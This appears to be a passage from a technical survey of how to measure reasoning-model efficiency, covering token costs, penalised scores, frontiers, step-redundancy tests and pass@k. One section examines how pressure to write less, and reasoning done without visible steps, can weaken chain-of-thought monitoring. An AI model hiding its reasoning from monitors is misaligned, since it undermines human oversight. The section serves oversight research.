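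*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) found that hidden reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the total cost of running reasoning models on seven benchmarks. A tester who counted only the visible answers would miss nearly all the computation.

### Larger models with shorter answers

Du and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen3.5. In a name such as 397B-A17B, the model has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for each token. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per parameter used per token, which gives the estimates in the fourth column:

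| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Operations per question (trillions) | Cost of the test | Cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 21.5% | 116,222 | 2,100 | $3.50 | 8.1 cents |
| 35B-A3B | 46.0% | 43,364 | 260 | $8.70 | 9.5 cents |
| 122B-A10B | 53.5% | 23,554 | 470 | $9.80 | 9.2 cents |
| 397B-A17B | 67.5% | 26,178 | 890 | $12.30 | 9.1 cents |

The largest model got three times as many questions right as the smallest, using less than a quarter as many tokens and less than half as much arithmetic. Du and colleagues call the extra tokens an "overthinking tax" and warn that they can make small models more expensive to run. At the prices they used, though, the 9B model was the cheapest of the four, and the cost per right answer hardly varied with size.

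Some of the 9B model's tokens may have been repeated text rather than reasoning. It averaged 200,282 tokens on mathematics questions and got 9% of them right. Du and colleagues had every model choose the most likely next token wherever the provider allowed it, which can make small reasoning models repeat themselves until they reach a limit. Artificial Analysis, by contrast, normally allows some randomness when it tests reasoning models.

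### The penalty decides the order

OckScore combines accuracy, in percentage points, with the average number of output tokens, T:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(T/10,000 + 1)

For GPT-5.5 at medium effort, this is 86.0 − 10 × ln(1.4692), or 82.2. At xhigh effort it is 90.0 − 10 × ln(2.3271), or 81.6. Medium effort therefore ranks first, but only because Du and colleagues set the penalty at 10:

| Penalty | GPT-5.5, medium | GPT-5.5, xhigh |
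|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| 5 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| 20 | 78.3 | 73.1 |

The order changes at a penalty of about 8.7. Du and colleagues chose 10 as a compromise between two estimates, and don't claim that it is the right trade-off between accuracy and tokens. One estimate, about 20, came from how much accuracy the best settings gained as they used more tokens. The other, between 2 and 6, came from 22 expectations about the ranking, such as that larger or newer models should beat smaller or older ones in the same family. Because those expectations helped set the penalty, a high OckScore for a large model is weak evidence that large models are more efficient, and the token counts are better evidence.

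Most of the ranking is stable when the penalty varies between 5 and 15, as Du and colleagues report, but first place changes. Their paper also appears to use two different penalties. In a separate experiment on shortening answers, they give Qwen3-4B-Thinking a score of 16.29 for 22.0% accuracy and 27,238 tokens, whereas the formula above gives 8.9. Their score matches a base-10 logarithm, which is equivalent to a penalty of about 4.3. At that penalty, GPT-5.5 would rank higher at xhigh effort than at medium.

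The logarithm also makes the score insensitive to waste in short answers. Going from 500 to 1,000 tokens lowers the score by half a point, while going from 20,000 to 40,000 lowers it by five. Models A and B, which are both 60% accurate but use 500 and 5,000 tokens per question, would score 59.5 and 55.9 respectively.

A buyer can avoid the arbitrary penalty by measuring computation in dollars. GPT-5.5 got eight more questions right at xhigh effort than at medium and cost $51.40 more, or about $6.40 for each additional right answer. Whether that is too much depends on what a right answer is worth to the buyer.

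### Why the gaps are probably larger than usual

Choosing questions for their high variance in token use makes differences between models easier to see, but it probably also exaggerates them. Suppose a concise model uses 2,000 tokens on each of ten questions, while a wordier one uses 4,000 on each of seven and 60,000 on each of the other three. Over all ten questions, the wordier model uses about 10 times as many tokens. Over only the three questions with the highest variance, it uses 30 times as many.

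Chance adds to the effect because a model sometimes repeats the same reasoning without making progress on a question it would answer briefly on another try, and one very long answer can be enough to get the question selected. If the same models are then tested, as they may have been here, any tendency to do this on those questions counts against them again.

The 26-fold gap therefore describes these 200 questions fairly but is a poor estimate of the gap in ordinary use. A tester can measure the exaggeration by running the same models on a random sample of the original questions. The models used to choose the questions should also differ from the ones being compared.

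OckBench's treatment of errors could have the opposite effect. It counts a run that ends in an error as a wrong answer but leaves the run's tokens out of the average. If long answers are more likely to time out, a wordy model will look more concise than it is.

### Output tokens in agent tasks

The best-known comparison for agents is in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In September 2026, both models scored 53 on the Intelligence Index at max effort, but GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task, and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

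GPT-6 Astra may have stopped too early on some tasks. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work from 44 occupations, it averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. It scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual Elo scale means judges would prefer its work to GPT-5.6 Sol's about 44% of the time.

This doesn't show that taking fewer turns caused the lower score, because the two models differ in many other ways. On Artificial Analysis's coding tests, GPT-6 Astra also used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored seven points higher. A better test would run GPT-6 Astra on the same GDPval tasks twice, the second time with an instruction to check and improve its work before finishing. If the extra turns raised its score, stopping early was at least part of the reason for the lower score.

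Newer figures cover different tasks. As Artificial Analysis announced in October, version 5 of the index dropped GDPval-AA and added tests of coding and scientific research. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task is now $6.24, nearly double the September figure, although its list price hasn't changed. Costs per task are therefore comparable only within one version of the index. The table uses version 5 figures from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* pages:

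| | GPT-6 Astra, max | Claude Fable 5.2, max | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 57 | 65 | |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 54.3 million | 275 million | 5.1 |
| Cost per task | $6.24 | $26.54 | 4.3 |
| Minutes per task | 19.2 | 44.1 | 2.3 |

Claude Fable 5.2 used five times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra but took 2.3 times as long, because it generated 103 tokens a second compared with GPT-6 Astra's 45. Claude Fable 5.2 also scored eight points higher, so these figures don't show how many of its tokens were unnecessary.

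A model can also be slow because it generates more text. In figures that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer per task than the larger Claude Opus 4.8 (13.5 minutes compared with 6.4) because it used more output tokens.

#### What agents read

Claude Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion tokens to complete the index, about 100 times as many as it wrote. Agents read this much because the input to each turn usually includes everything from the earlier turns. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each turn adds 1,000 tokens of its own output. After 50 turns it has written 50,000 tokens and read 1,725,000. If it finished in 25 turns, it would write half as much but read less than a third as much, so counting only output tokens would understate the saving.

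Providers charge less for cached input, which they have already processed and stored. Claude Fable 5.2's output for the index cost about $11,000 at the list price of $40 per million tokens. Its input would cost $226,000 at the full price of $8 per million, but $4,500 if all of it qualified for the 98% cache discount. With 95% of it cached, the input would cost about $15,600, more than the output.

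These discounts can make cost and token use move in opposite directions. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol used 10% to 30% more output tokens than GPT-6 Sol, which it replaced in September. At max effort it cost 31% less per task, although the list prices for new input and output were the same. Part of the drop came from OpenAI halving the price of cached input. The new model may also have processed fewer input tokens.

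Price also depends on where a model runs. Wani and colleagues at the computer maker Lenovo compared cloud prices for six open models with the cost of running them on a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The cloud cost between 2 and 26 times as much. Running Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the science test GPQA Diamond cost $4.89 in the cloud and $0.19 on the server. The comparison assumes that the server stays busy, and frequent idle time would raise its cost per token.

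Their measurements also show that operation counts don't fully predict speed. On that server, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B generated 44,400 tokens a second and Qwen3-32B generated 32,300. The larger model was faster because it uses only 17 billion parameters per token, while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion. If speed depended only on the number of operations, the larger model would have been nearly 90% faster, but it was 37% faster.

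A report on agents should give new input tokens, cached input tokens and output tokens separately, along with the number of turns and the date of the prices. Readers can then recalculate the cost when prices change.

### Ratios

The simplest way to combine accuracy and computation is to divide accuracy by the number of tokens used, but this can reward methods that make a model much less accurate. *EffiReason-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods of shortening reasoning on six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One method, Chain-of-Draft, tells a model to keep each step to a very short note. On school mathematics problems, it cut Qwen2.5-7B's output from 293 tokens to 46 and its accuracy from 91% to 65%, so accuracy per token more than quadrupled.

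Huang and colleagues propose the E³-Score to prevent this. It compares a method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using two ratios. The first, a, is the new odds of a right answer divided by the old odds. The second, b, is the old number of tokens divided by the new number. With A₀ as the original accuracy, the score is

E³ = 1 / (A₀/a + (1 − A₀)/b)

Ordinary reasoning has an E³ of 1. For Chain-of-Draft, a is 0.19 and b is 6.4, so E³ is 0.21, which correctly shows that the change is bad.

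However, saving tokens raises the score very little when the original accuracy is high, as it is for the models people are most likely to use. If a method kept Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 90.6% and halved its tokens, it would score only 1.05. Even if it used almost no tokens, it couldn't score above 1.10. For Llama 1B, the smallest model tested, the equivalent limit is 4.5 because its original accuracy was only 22%.

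Wani and colleagues' Token Economy Score divides the accuracy gained from reasoning, in percentage points, by the factor by which token use increases. A gain of 5 points for 5 times as many tokens scores 1, which they treat as breaking even. They applied the score to 27 model configurations on seven benchmarks, taking most token counts from Artificial Analysis.

The average score was highest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and also above 1 on coding and following instructions. It was low on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which Wani and colleagues class as tests of recalled knowledge. They conclude that the structure of a task predicts the value of reasoning better than its difficulty does. This is plausible, since reasoning can't supply a fact that a model doesn't know. But they acknowledge that a model that is already accurate has little room to improve, and their results don't distinguish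 between these explanations.

When reasoning lowers accuracy, the formula wrongly gives a better score to a model that uses more tokens for the same loss. A loss of 10 points scores −5 with twice as many tokens and −1 with 10 times as many.

### Frontiers

A tester can compare settings without choosing an exchange rate between accuracy and computation by plotting one against the other and marking the frontier. A setting is on the frontier if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A buyer can ignore all the other settings.

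GPT-5.4 at medium effort is on OckBench's frontier for accuracy against tokens used, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is far from it. When price replaces tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is on the frontier and GPT-5.4 at medium effort is not, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was cheaper and slightly more accurate. GPT-5.5 at medium, high and xhigh effort is on both frontiers. Claude Opus 4.7 is on neither, because GPT-5.5 at medium effort was more accurate, used fewer tokens and cost less.

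Small differences can decide which settings are on a frontier. If GPT-5.4 had got two more of the 200 questions right, it would have been on the frontier for price. Testers should show the uncertainty around each point and keep settings that are only narrowly beaten.

A model can also be on a frontier without being efficient, because the most accurate model is always on it, however much computation it uses. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Fable 5.2 was the only non-OpenAI model on the frontier for output tokens. It had the highest score and one of the highest token counts.

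A frontier is the best main result for an efficiency test because it shows the whole tradeoff and lets each reader choose a balance. A penalised score is useful when a reader needs a single ranking, if the tester explains the penalty and shows how changing it affects the ranking. Ratios are suitable for describing a change to one model but not for ranking different models.

### Easy and hard questions

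Average token use can hide waste on easy questions. Suppose two models each answer 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. One uses 5,000 tokens on every question, while the other uses 500 on each easy one and 9,500 on each hard one, so both average 5,000. If they get the same questions right, the first model probably used ten times as many tokens as it needed on the easy half.

OptimalThinkingBench, which Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues published in 2025, tests for this problem. According to Du and colleagues, it includes easy and hard tasks and measures how well a model adapts its computation to them. A model can fail by thinking too much about easy tasks or too little about hard ones.

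OckBench can't detect much waste on easy questions, because its filter removes the ones nearly every model gets right. Even among the remaining questions, OpenAI's models generally used more tokens as questions got harder, while Gemini 3 Pro used around 20,000 on almost all of them. A test of efficiency should include some questions that every model can answer and report the token counts for those questions separately.

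### Matching effort settings

The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra's version 5 results show how much one model can vary:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
| Medium (default) | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

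Moving from low to medium effort took 0.9 million extra tokens per additional point, and moving from high to max took 14 million. A tester who ran only max effort would conclude that GPT-6 Astra needs 54.3 million tokens, although it can get within two points of its max-effort score with fewer than half as many.

Wani and colleagues found the same kind of diminishing return in other models. The increases in tokens here follow from their published scores:

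| Model and change in effort | Test | Tokens multiplied by | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | MMLU-Pro | 5.9 | +1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | AIME 2025 | 2.3 | +2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, medium to xhigh | LiveCodeBench (coding) | 3.3 | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond | 2.7 | −1.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Humanity's Last Exam | 1.6 | +2.4 points |

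They interpret the two losses as signs that too much reasoning can make answers worse, but the losses are too small to establish that. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.7 points is only three or four questions. There is much stronger evidence that the highest settings often bring little benefit.

Since effort levels with the same name aren't equivalent across models, testers should match settings by measured results instead:

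1. Run every effort level of every model on the same questions, and record accuracy, tokens, cost and time for each.
2. Compare models at equal accuracy or at equal cost. If no two levels match, estimate the missing point from the levels on either side. GPT-6 Astra, for example, would need about 23 million tokens for a score of 54, so a model that scored 54 with 30 million would be using 30% more.
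3. Report the default level as well, since many users never change it, and the highest level if the test is also meant to show capability.
4. Choose a recommended level on one set of questions and test it on another. Otherwise a level that did well by luck will look better than it is.

Setting the same token limit for every model is not a good substitute. A model that doesn't know about the limit may reach it while still reasoning and give no answer. Artificial Analysis lets each reasoning model use the maximum its developer allows, which avoids cutting answers short but gives some models a higher limit than others. Either way, the tester should report the limit and the share of answers that reached it.

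Testers should also report the median, because a few extremely long answers can dominate the average. In one comparison, the version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning generated 870,000 output tokens and the version with reasoning generated 48,000. Wani and colleagues suspected a malfunction, such as an endless loop, and excluded the comparison. A tester can leave such a run out of a comparison of reasoning, but should still report it, because a customer would pay for those tokens.

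## Finding reasoning that adds nothing

A model may write a long answer because the problem is hard, or because it keeps going over work it has already finished. Token counts, such as those on OckBench, can't separate the two. *Know When to Stop* (2026) criticizes research on "overthinking", the usual name for this waste, for judging reasoning mainly by its length. A tester has to find out whether the model needed the reasoning, and there are three ways to try:

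1. Cut the reasoning short at different points, make the model answer at once, and find the earliest point at which it gets the answer right.
2. Remove one step at a time and see whether the answer changes.
3. Compare the reasoning with the shortest sound solution known.

These tests can disagree even on simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has to work out how many pens there are in 23 boxes of 18, and writes eight steps:

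| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up 23 × 18 |
| 2 | Works out 414 |
| 3 | Check: 20 × 18 + 3 × 18 = 414 |
| 4 | Check: 25 × 18 − 2 × 18 = 414 |
| 5 | The check from step 3 again |
| 6 | Check: 414 ÷ 18 = 23 |
| 7 | Check: 23 × 9 = 207, and twice that is 414 |
| 8 | States the answer |

The model can already answer if the tester cuts the reasoning after step 2, so 75% of the steps look redundant. When the tester removes one step at a time, all eight look redundant, even step 2, because 414 also appears in later steps. The shortest sound solution is steps 1, 2 and 8, which makes the five checks redundant. None of these results shows whether the checks were worth doing.

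### Cutting the reasoning short

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, define the redundancy of a correct answer as

ρ = 1 − k*/N

Here N is the number of steps, and k* is the smallest number of steps after which the model answers correctly when forced to stop. For the pens example, ρ is 1 − 2/8, or 75%.

They gave four open models 60 school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, with three attempts at each. A program divided the reasoning into steps at blank lines and at words such as "So" and "Wait". For each of the 1,880 correct attempts, the researchers cut the reasoning at successive points, inserted the marker that ends the model's thinking, and left room for only a short answer. They then had GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning stage, answer from the same partial reasoning. The table shows the average redundancy according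 to each judge:

| Model | GSM8K, model itself | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini | MATH-500, model itself | MATH-500, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 93% | 60% | 91% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68% | 34% | 61% | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91% | 34% | 91% | 31% |

In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the first step was enough to reach the answer in at least half of the correct attempts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 86 steps on one question about the domain of log x², although the first contained enough to answer it. The rest derived the same result in a dozen ways and discussed which base the logarithm had. But a problem about converting between number bases needed all 45 of its steps.

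Difficulty did explain part of the length. DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.6 steps on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 19 on the hardest, while its redundancy fell from 72% to 59%. The other three models showed the same pattern.

The percentages probably overstate the waste. Zhai and colleagues never asked the model for an answer before the first step, so they can't tell whether that step helped or the model could have answered without it. Their rule also accepts the first right answer, even if the model would give a wrong one a step later. A model with an independent 20% chance of guessing correctly at each of five early points would have a 67% chance of being right at least once.

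*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses a stricter test. It collects several answers after each reasoning step, and before the first, then takes the earliest point with the highest accuracy. Suppose that, of ten answers at each point, 3 are right after no steps, 6 after step 1 and 10 from step 2 onwards. The model then needed two steps, though a single lucky answer after step 1 could have suggested it needed only one. This test can overestimate the steps needed, because a late point may score 10 instead of 9 by chance. Taking the earliest point within a small margin of the best score would reduce that error.

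*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) identifies the earliest step at which the model's trial answer matches its own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Across five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after that step. Zhai and colleagues found a much higher share, 61% to 93%, but their models and questions were also different, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the definition.

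#### When the judges disagree

On MATH-500, Qwen3-30B could do without 91% of its steps, while GPT-4o mini could do without only 31%. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at extracting answers from text in its own style. Qwen3 may also be better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini and able to finish more of the problem without writing out the steps. Asking both models to answer with no reasoning to read would help distinguish these explanations.

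The model being tested is the right judge of how much reasoning it needs. An outside judge measures how much reasoning another reader would need to reach the answer. A tester who uses only an outside judge should keep the same one throughout, because a stronger judge will make every model look more wasteful.

#### Hindsight

The tester knows the right answer and can identify where the model first reaches it, but the model must decide when to stop without knowing which answer is right. Zhai and colleagues tested a simple rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning when the last number in two consecutive steps was the same. The rule removed 68% of the words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often restates an intermediate figure before it finishes the calculation. Redundancy is therefore closer to an upper limit on the possible saving than to an estimate of it.

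### Removing single steps

Zhai and colleagues also deleted steps one at a time. On MATH-500, only 80 of 8,507 deletions (0.9%) changed the answer, and on GSM8K, 125 of 3,042 (4.1%) did.

This is weak evidence of waste, for the same reason that step 2 of the pen problem looked redundant. Models repeat their results, so the answer usually still appears elsewhere in the text. In another experiment, the last 5% of QwQ-32B's reasoning was enough to recover the answer every time. A model missing a step from the middle can copy the result from the end. If an essential step appears twice, each copy will look unnecessary, although the model needs one of them.

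A better version would delete the step and everything after it, then let the model continue from there several times. If the model does equally well with and without the step, it didn't need the step. This takes far more computation, so a tester would probably have to check only a sample of steps.

### Comparing with a known solution

For most questions, nobody can be sure what the shortest solution is, so a tester can compare against the shortest correct answer the model has produced. When DeepSeek-R1 had solved a MATH-500 problem three times, the shortest of its three answers was on average 16% shorter than one picked at random. This saving is smaller than the 69% from cutting its reasoning short, but it comes from complete answers that the model wrote.

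*ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by generating logic puzzles together with their solutions. A program starts from a conclusion and works backwards, adding the statements that would prove it, then the statements that would prove those. The last layer becomes the premises, and the program adds irrelevant premises to them. The puzzles use invented categories such as "babypus", so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

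Every statement has a logical depth, which is the number of layers of inference between it and the premises. If Rex is a dog, all dogs are vertebrates, and all vertebrates are animals, then "Rex is a vertebrate" has a depth of 1 and "Rex is an animal" has a depth of 2. The puzzles range in depth from 3 to 11, with 100 at each level.

Models reply in their own words, and two programs turn each reply into a logical structure. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, goes through the reply sentence by sentence, marks the sentences that reflect on earlier work, and extracts each logical statement as an assertion or a plan. Its F1 was 94% on 1,000 hand-labelled samples. A rule-based program then checks whether each assertion follows from the premises and calculates its depth. This program counts a reflection as effective only if a new or deeper statement follows within about five sentences.

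Fu and colleagues think of efficiency as logical depth divided by tokens. Their published score averages a scaled version of this ratio with a measure of how far into the reply the model makes its last new, correct inference. A model loses points if it makes that inference halfway through and then restates its work.

They tested 17 models, eight of them both with and without a thinking mode, and counted these as 25 models. They then sorted them into four patterns by the depth reached and the computation used on the hardest puzzles. The table shows one example of each, with depth per 1,000 tokens worked out from the published figures:

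| Pattern | Example | Puzzles solved | Average depth reached (of 11) | Tokens | Depth per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Wanderer: explores widely and gets far | Qwen3-235B-thinking | 51% | 10.5 | 16,800 | 0.6 |
| Effective Solver: gets far by a direct route | Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 63% | 10.3 | 3,500 | 2.9 |
| Hollow Mimic: writes a lot and makes little progress | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3% | 4.8 | 6,000 | 0.8 |
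| Lazy Guesser: writes little and makes little progress | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5% | 2.9 | 700 | 4.1 |

Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost the same depth as Qwen3-235B with about a fifth of the tokens, which is good evidence that Qwen3-235B's extra length wasn't necessary for these puzzles. But the ratio in the last column, like accuracy per token, can favour a weak model. Here it favours Qwen2.5-32B, which solved one puzzle in 20. The published efficiency score has the same weakness, averaging 0.62 for Lazy Guessers and 0.60 for Effective Solvers.

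The four patterns are convenient labels. Fu and colleagues told the clustering program to make four groups, so the result isn't evidence that there are exactly four. One group, Deep Wanderer, has only one member, and they acknowledge that the boundaries between groups are fuzzy.

On easier puzzles, the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote more reflective sentences than their 32-billion-parameter teacher model, but their reflections were of lower quality. Counting phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" therefore can't show whether a model's checks are useful.

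ReEfBench doesn't measure what a check is worth either. A check that confirms a correct conclusion produces no new or deeper statement, so the benchmark's rules would treat all five checks on the pens as ineffective. The method is good at finding aimless repetition in problems with a known logical structure.

### Why models continue after finding the answer

Zhai and colleagues blame idle reasoning on training that rewards a right answer and ignores length. In their mathematical model, a problem needs K successful moves, and each attempt at a move succeeds with probability p. At every step, a system can attempt a move, write something idle such as a restatement, or stop. Its reward is 1 if it has made K successful moves when it stops, and 0 otherwise. They present a theorem that no system whose reasoning has a finite average length can get the highest possible reward.

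Suppose K is 1 and p is 50%. A system that always stops after three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time, and one that stops after ten succeeds 99.9%. Another attempt always raises the success rate a little, so stopping is never optimal.

This holds only if the system can't tell when it has succeeded. If it can, it should keep trying until its first success and then stop, which takes two attempts on average and always works eventually. The proof relies on a comparison with a system that can detect whether it has made enough successful moves. So the theorem describes a model that can't recognize its own right answers. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this happens, and identifies failure to stop as the main form of overthinking during verification.

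The theorem also doesn't explain why systems write text that adds nothing. In the mathematical model, a restatement doesn't change the reward, so a system has no reason to include or omit one. Rewarding only right answers therefore permits waste, and Zhai and colleagues' main remedy, a penalty for each step, would discourage it. With a penalty of λ, another step is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than λ. Choosing λ requires an estimate of how valuable a check is.

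### Which checks are worth doing

A check pays for itself when

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check corrects it × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose that step 2 of the pen problem is wrong 4% of the time, and that each different check corrects 75% of the errors that remain. A check takes 100 tokens at $10 per million, or a tenth of a cent. Over 10,000 problems of this kind, step 2 produces 400 errors and each check costs $10:

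| Check | Errors corrected | Worth doing if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 300 | 3 cents |
| Step 4 | 75 | 13 cents |
| Step 5 (repeats step 3) | 0 | Never |
| Step 6 | 19 | 53 cents |
| Step 7 | 5 | $2.13 |

If an error costs 10 cents, step 3 is the only check worth doing. If it costs $1, steps 3, 4 and 6 are worth doing. If it costs $100, every check is worth doing except step 5, which presumably repeats any mistake that step 3 made. Real checks are rarely this independent, so the later ones will usually be worth less than the table shows.

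The redundancy score is 75% in all of these cases because it is calculated from one correct answer at a time. The main objection to such scores is that a step that didn't change one answer may prevent errors in others, which is true here. Every check looks useless when step 2 is correct, and all 300 errors that step 3 corrects are in attempts where step 2 was wrong. A tester therefore has to evaluate a kind of check over many attempts, including those where the model first went wrong.

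Checking can also introduce errors. If step 3 wrongly overturned 4% of right answers, it would introduce 384 errors while correcting 300, so removing it would improve accuracy as well as save tokens. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) studies this risk by tracking whether a model's answer is right as it reasons past the minimum it needed.

A check that leaves the answer unchanged can still help a model decide whether to abstain. With an error penalty of 9, a model that is 85% sure should decline. Suppose that right answers always pass a check and wrong ones pass 25% of the time. An answer that passes then has a 0.85/(0.85 + 0.15 × 0.25), or 96%, chance of being right, so the model should give it. A redundancy test that compares only answers would miss this benefit.

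Testers can estimate these rates by planting mistakes. They could change 414 to 424 in half of the attempts, let the model continue from step 3, and count how many planted errors it corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones. Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own, so testers should also compare accuracy with and without the check on problems without planted errors.

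### Unwritten reasoning and oversight

The written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A model might compute 414 before it writes anything, or generating the text might help it in ways that aren't visible in the words. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures whether the model still needs the information in a step, not whether writing the step helped.

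This objection is less serious for a test that compares results. If a model solves as many problems just as reliably when it writes half as much, the other half was unnecessary, whatever happened inside the model. The objection is much stronger against a tester who reads the steps and labels some as waste. It also matters to anyone who reads the steps to oversee the model, for example by looking for signs of planned misbehavior.

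In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. One reason is that models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

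If a model can solve a problem this way, a test that starts from zero steps will count all of its written reasoning as redundant. A penalty on tokens would then encourage the model to leave that reasoning out, which would give a monitor less to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urges developers to consider how their decisions affect this kind of oversight.

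The evidence so far suggests that moderate pressure to write less does limited damage. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models to write less, using a hard limit, a target length in the prompt, or a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. In one test, they added a misleading hint to medical questions, such as a claim that most doctors choose a particular wrong option. Another model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The judging model's score usually fell by 0.1 or less, out of a maximum of 1. But with the shortest target length, it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

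In 11 of 15 settings, the shorter reasoning was also a worse guide to how the models would answer similar questions, mainly because the models had become less consistent. This makes them less reliable as well as harder to oversee, and a tester who compared one answer from before training with one from after could easily miss the change.

Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that compressing a model's reasoning made it harder to monitor, and that further training made it easier again by rewarding reasoning that was informative about the model's output. The compression was fairly gentle, since it penalized only answers longer than the median, and only on questions where every attempt was right.

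Avoiding token penalties won't be enough to preserve oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some architecture changes also improve models' ability to reason without written steps. But developers choose whether to use a penalty, and they can test its effect. They should measure whether a monitor can detect what influenced a model's answers, both before and after training the model to write less.

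## Testing repeated attempts and repeated tasks

A system that writes short answers can still waste computation by making unnecessary attempts at a question or by solving the same task again.

### What another attempt adds

The usual measure of repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then, as *MaP* (2025) sets out,

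pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the k-th attempt adds p(1 − p)^(k−1) to the chance of at least one success, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. With p = 0.3, the first three attempts add 0.30, 0.21 and 0.147, for a total of 66%. A system that makes up to three attempts but stops at its first success reaches the same 66% with 2.2 attempts on average, so one that always makes all three wastes about a quarter of them. Both systems need a checker that can recognize success, such as a set of software tests.

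Testers don't know p, so they run n attempts at a task, count the c that succeed, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain two failures, so pass@2 is 53%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this estimator to the 2021 paper on Codex, an early code-writing model, and warns against using it with the test cases that a single program passes counted as separate attempts. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that n should be two to four times k for a stable result.

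Further attempts usually add less than the formula suggests, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 60% of the time and can't solve the other half at all. Its average on one attempt is still 30%:

| Attempt | Added if every task has p = 0.3 | Added in the mixed set | Chance of success in the mixed set after earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 30 points | 30% |
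| 2 | 21 points | 12 points | 17% |
| 3 | 14.7 points | 4.8 points | 8% |

In the mixed set, each failure is evidence that the task is beyond the model, and pass@3 is 47% instead of 66%. Testers should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and average the results, rather than putting the average p into the formula.

Failures do cluster in practice. In *PreAct*, Li (2026) ran agents on 15 phone tasks. The same three tasks failed in all three runs with Gemini 3 Flash and in one run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If every task had failed independently a third of the time, the chance of three or more failing all four times would be less than one in 1,000. Li attributes these failures to the test's interface, which includes a brightness slider that doesn't respond to scrolling, so more attempts would have been wasted.

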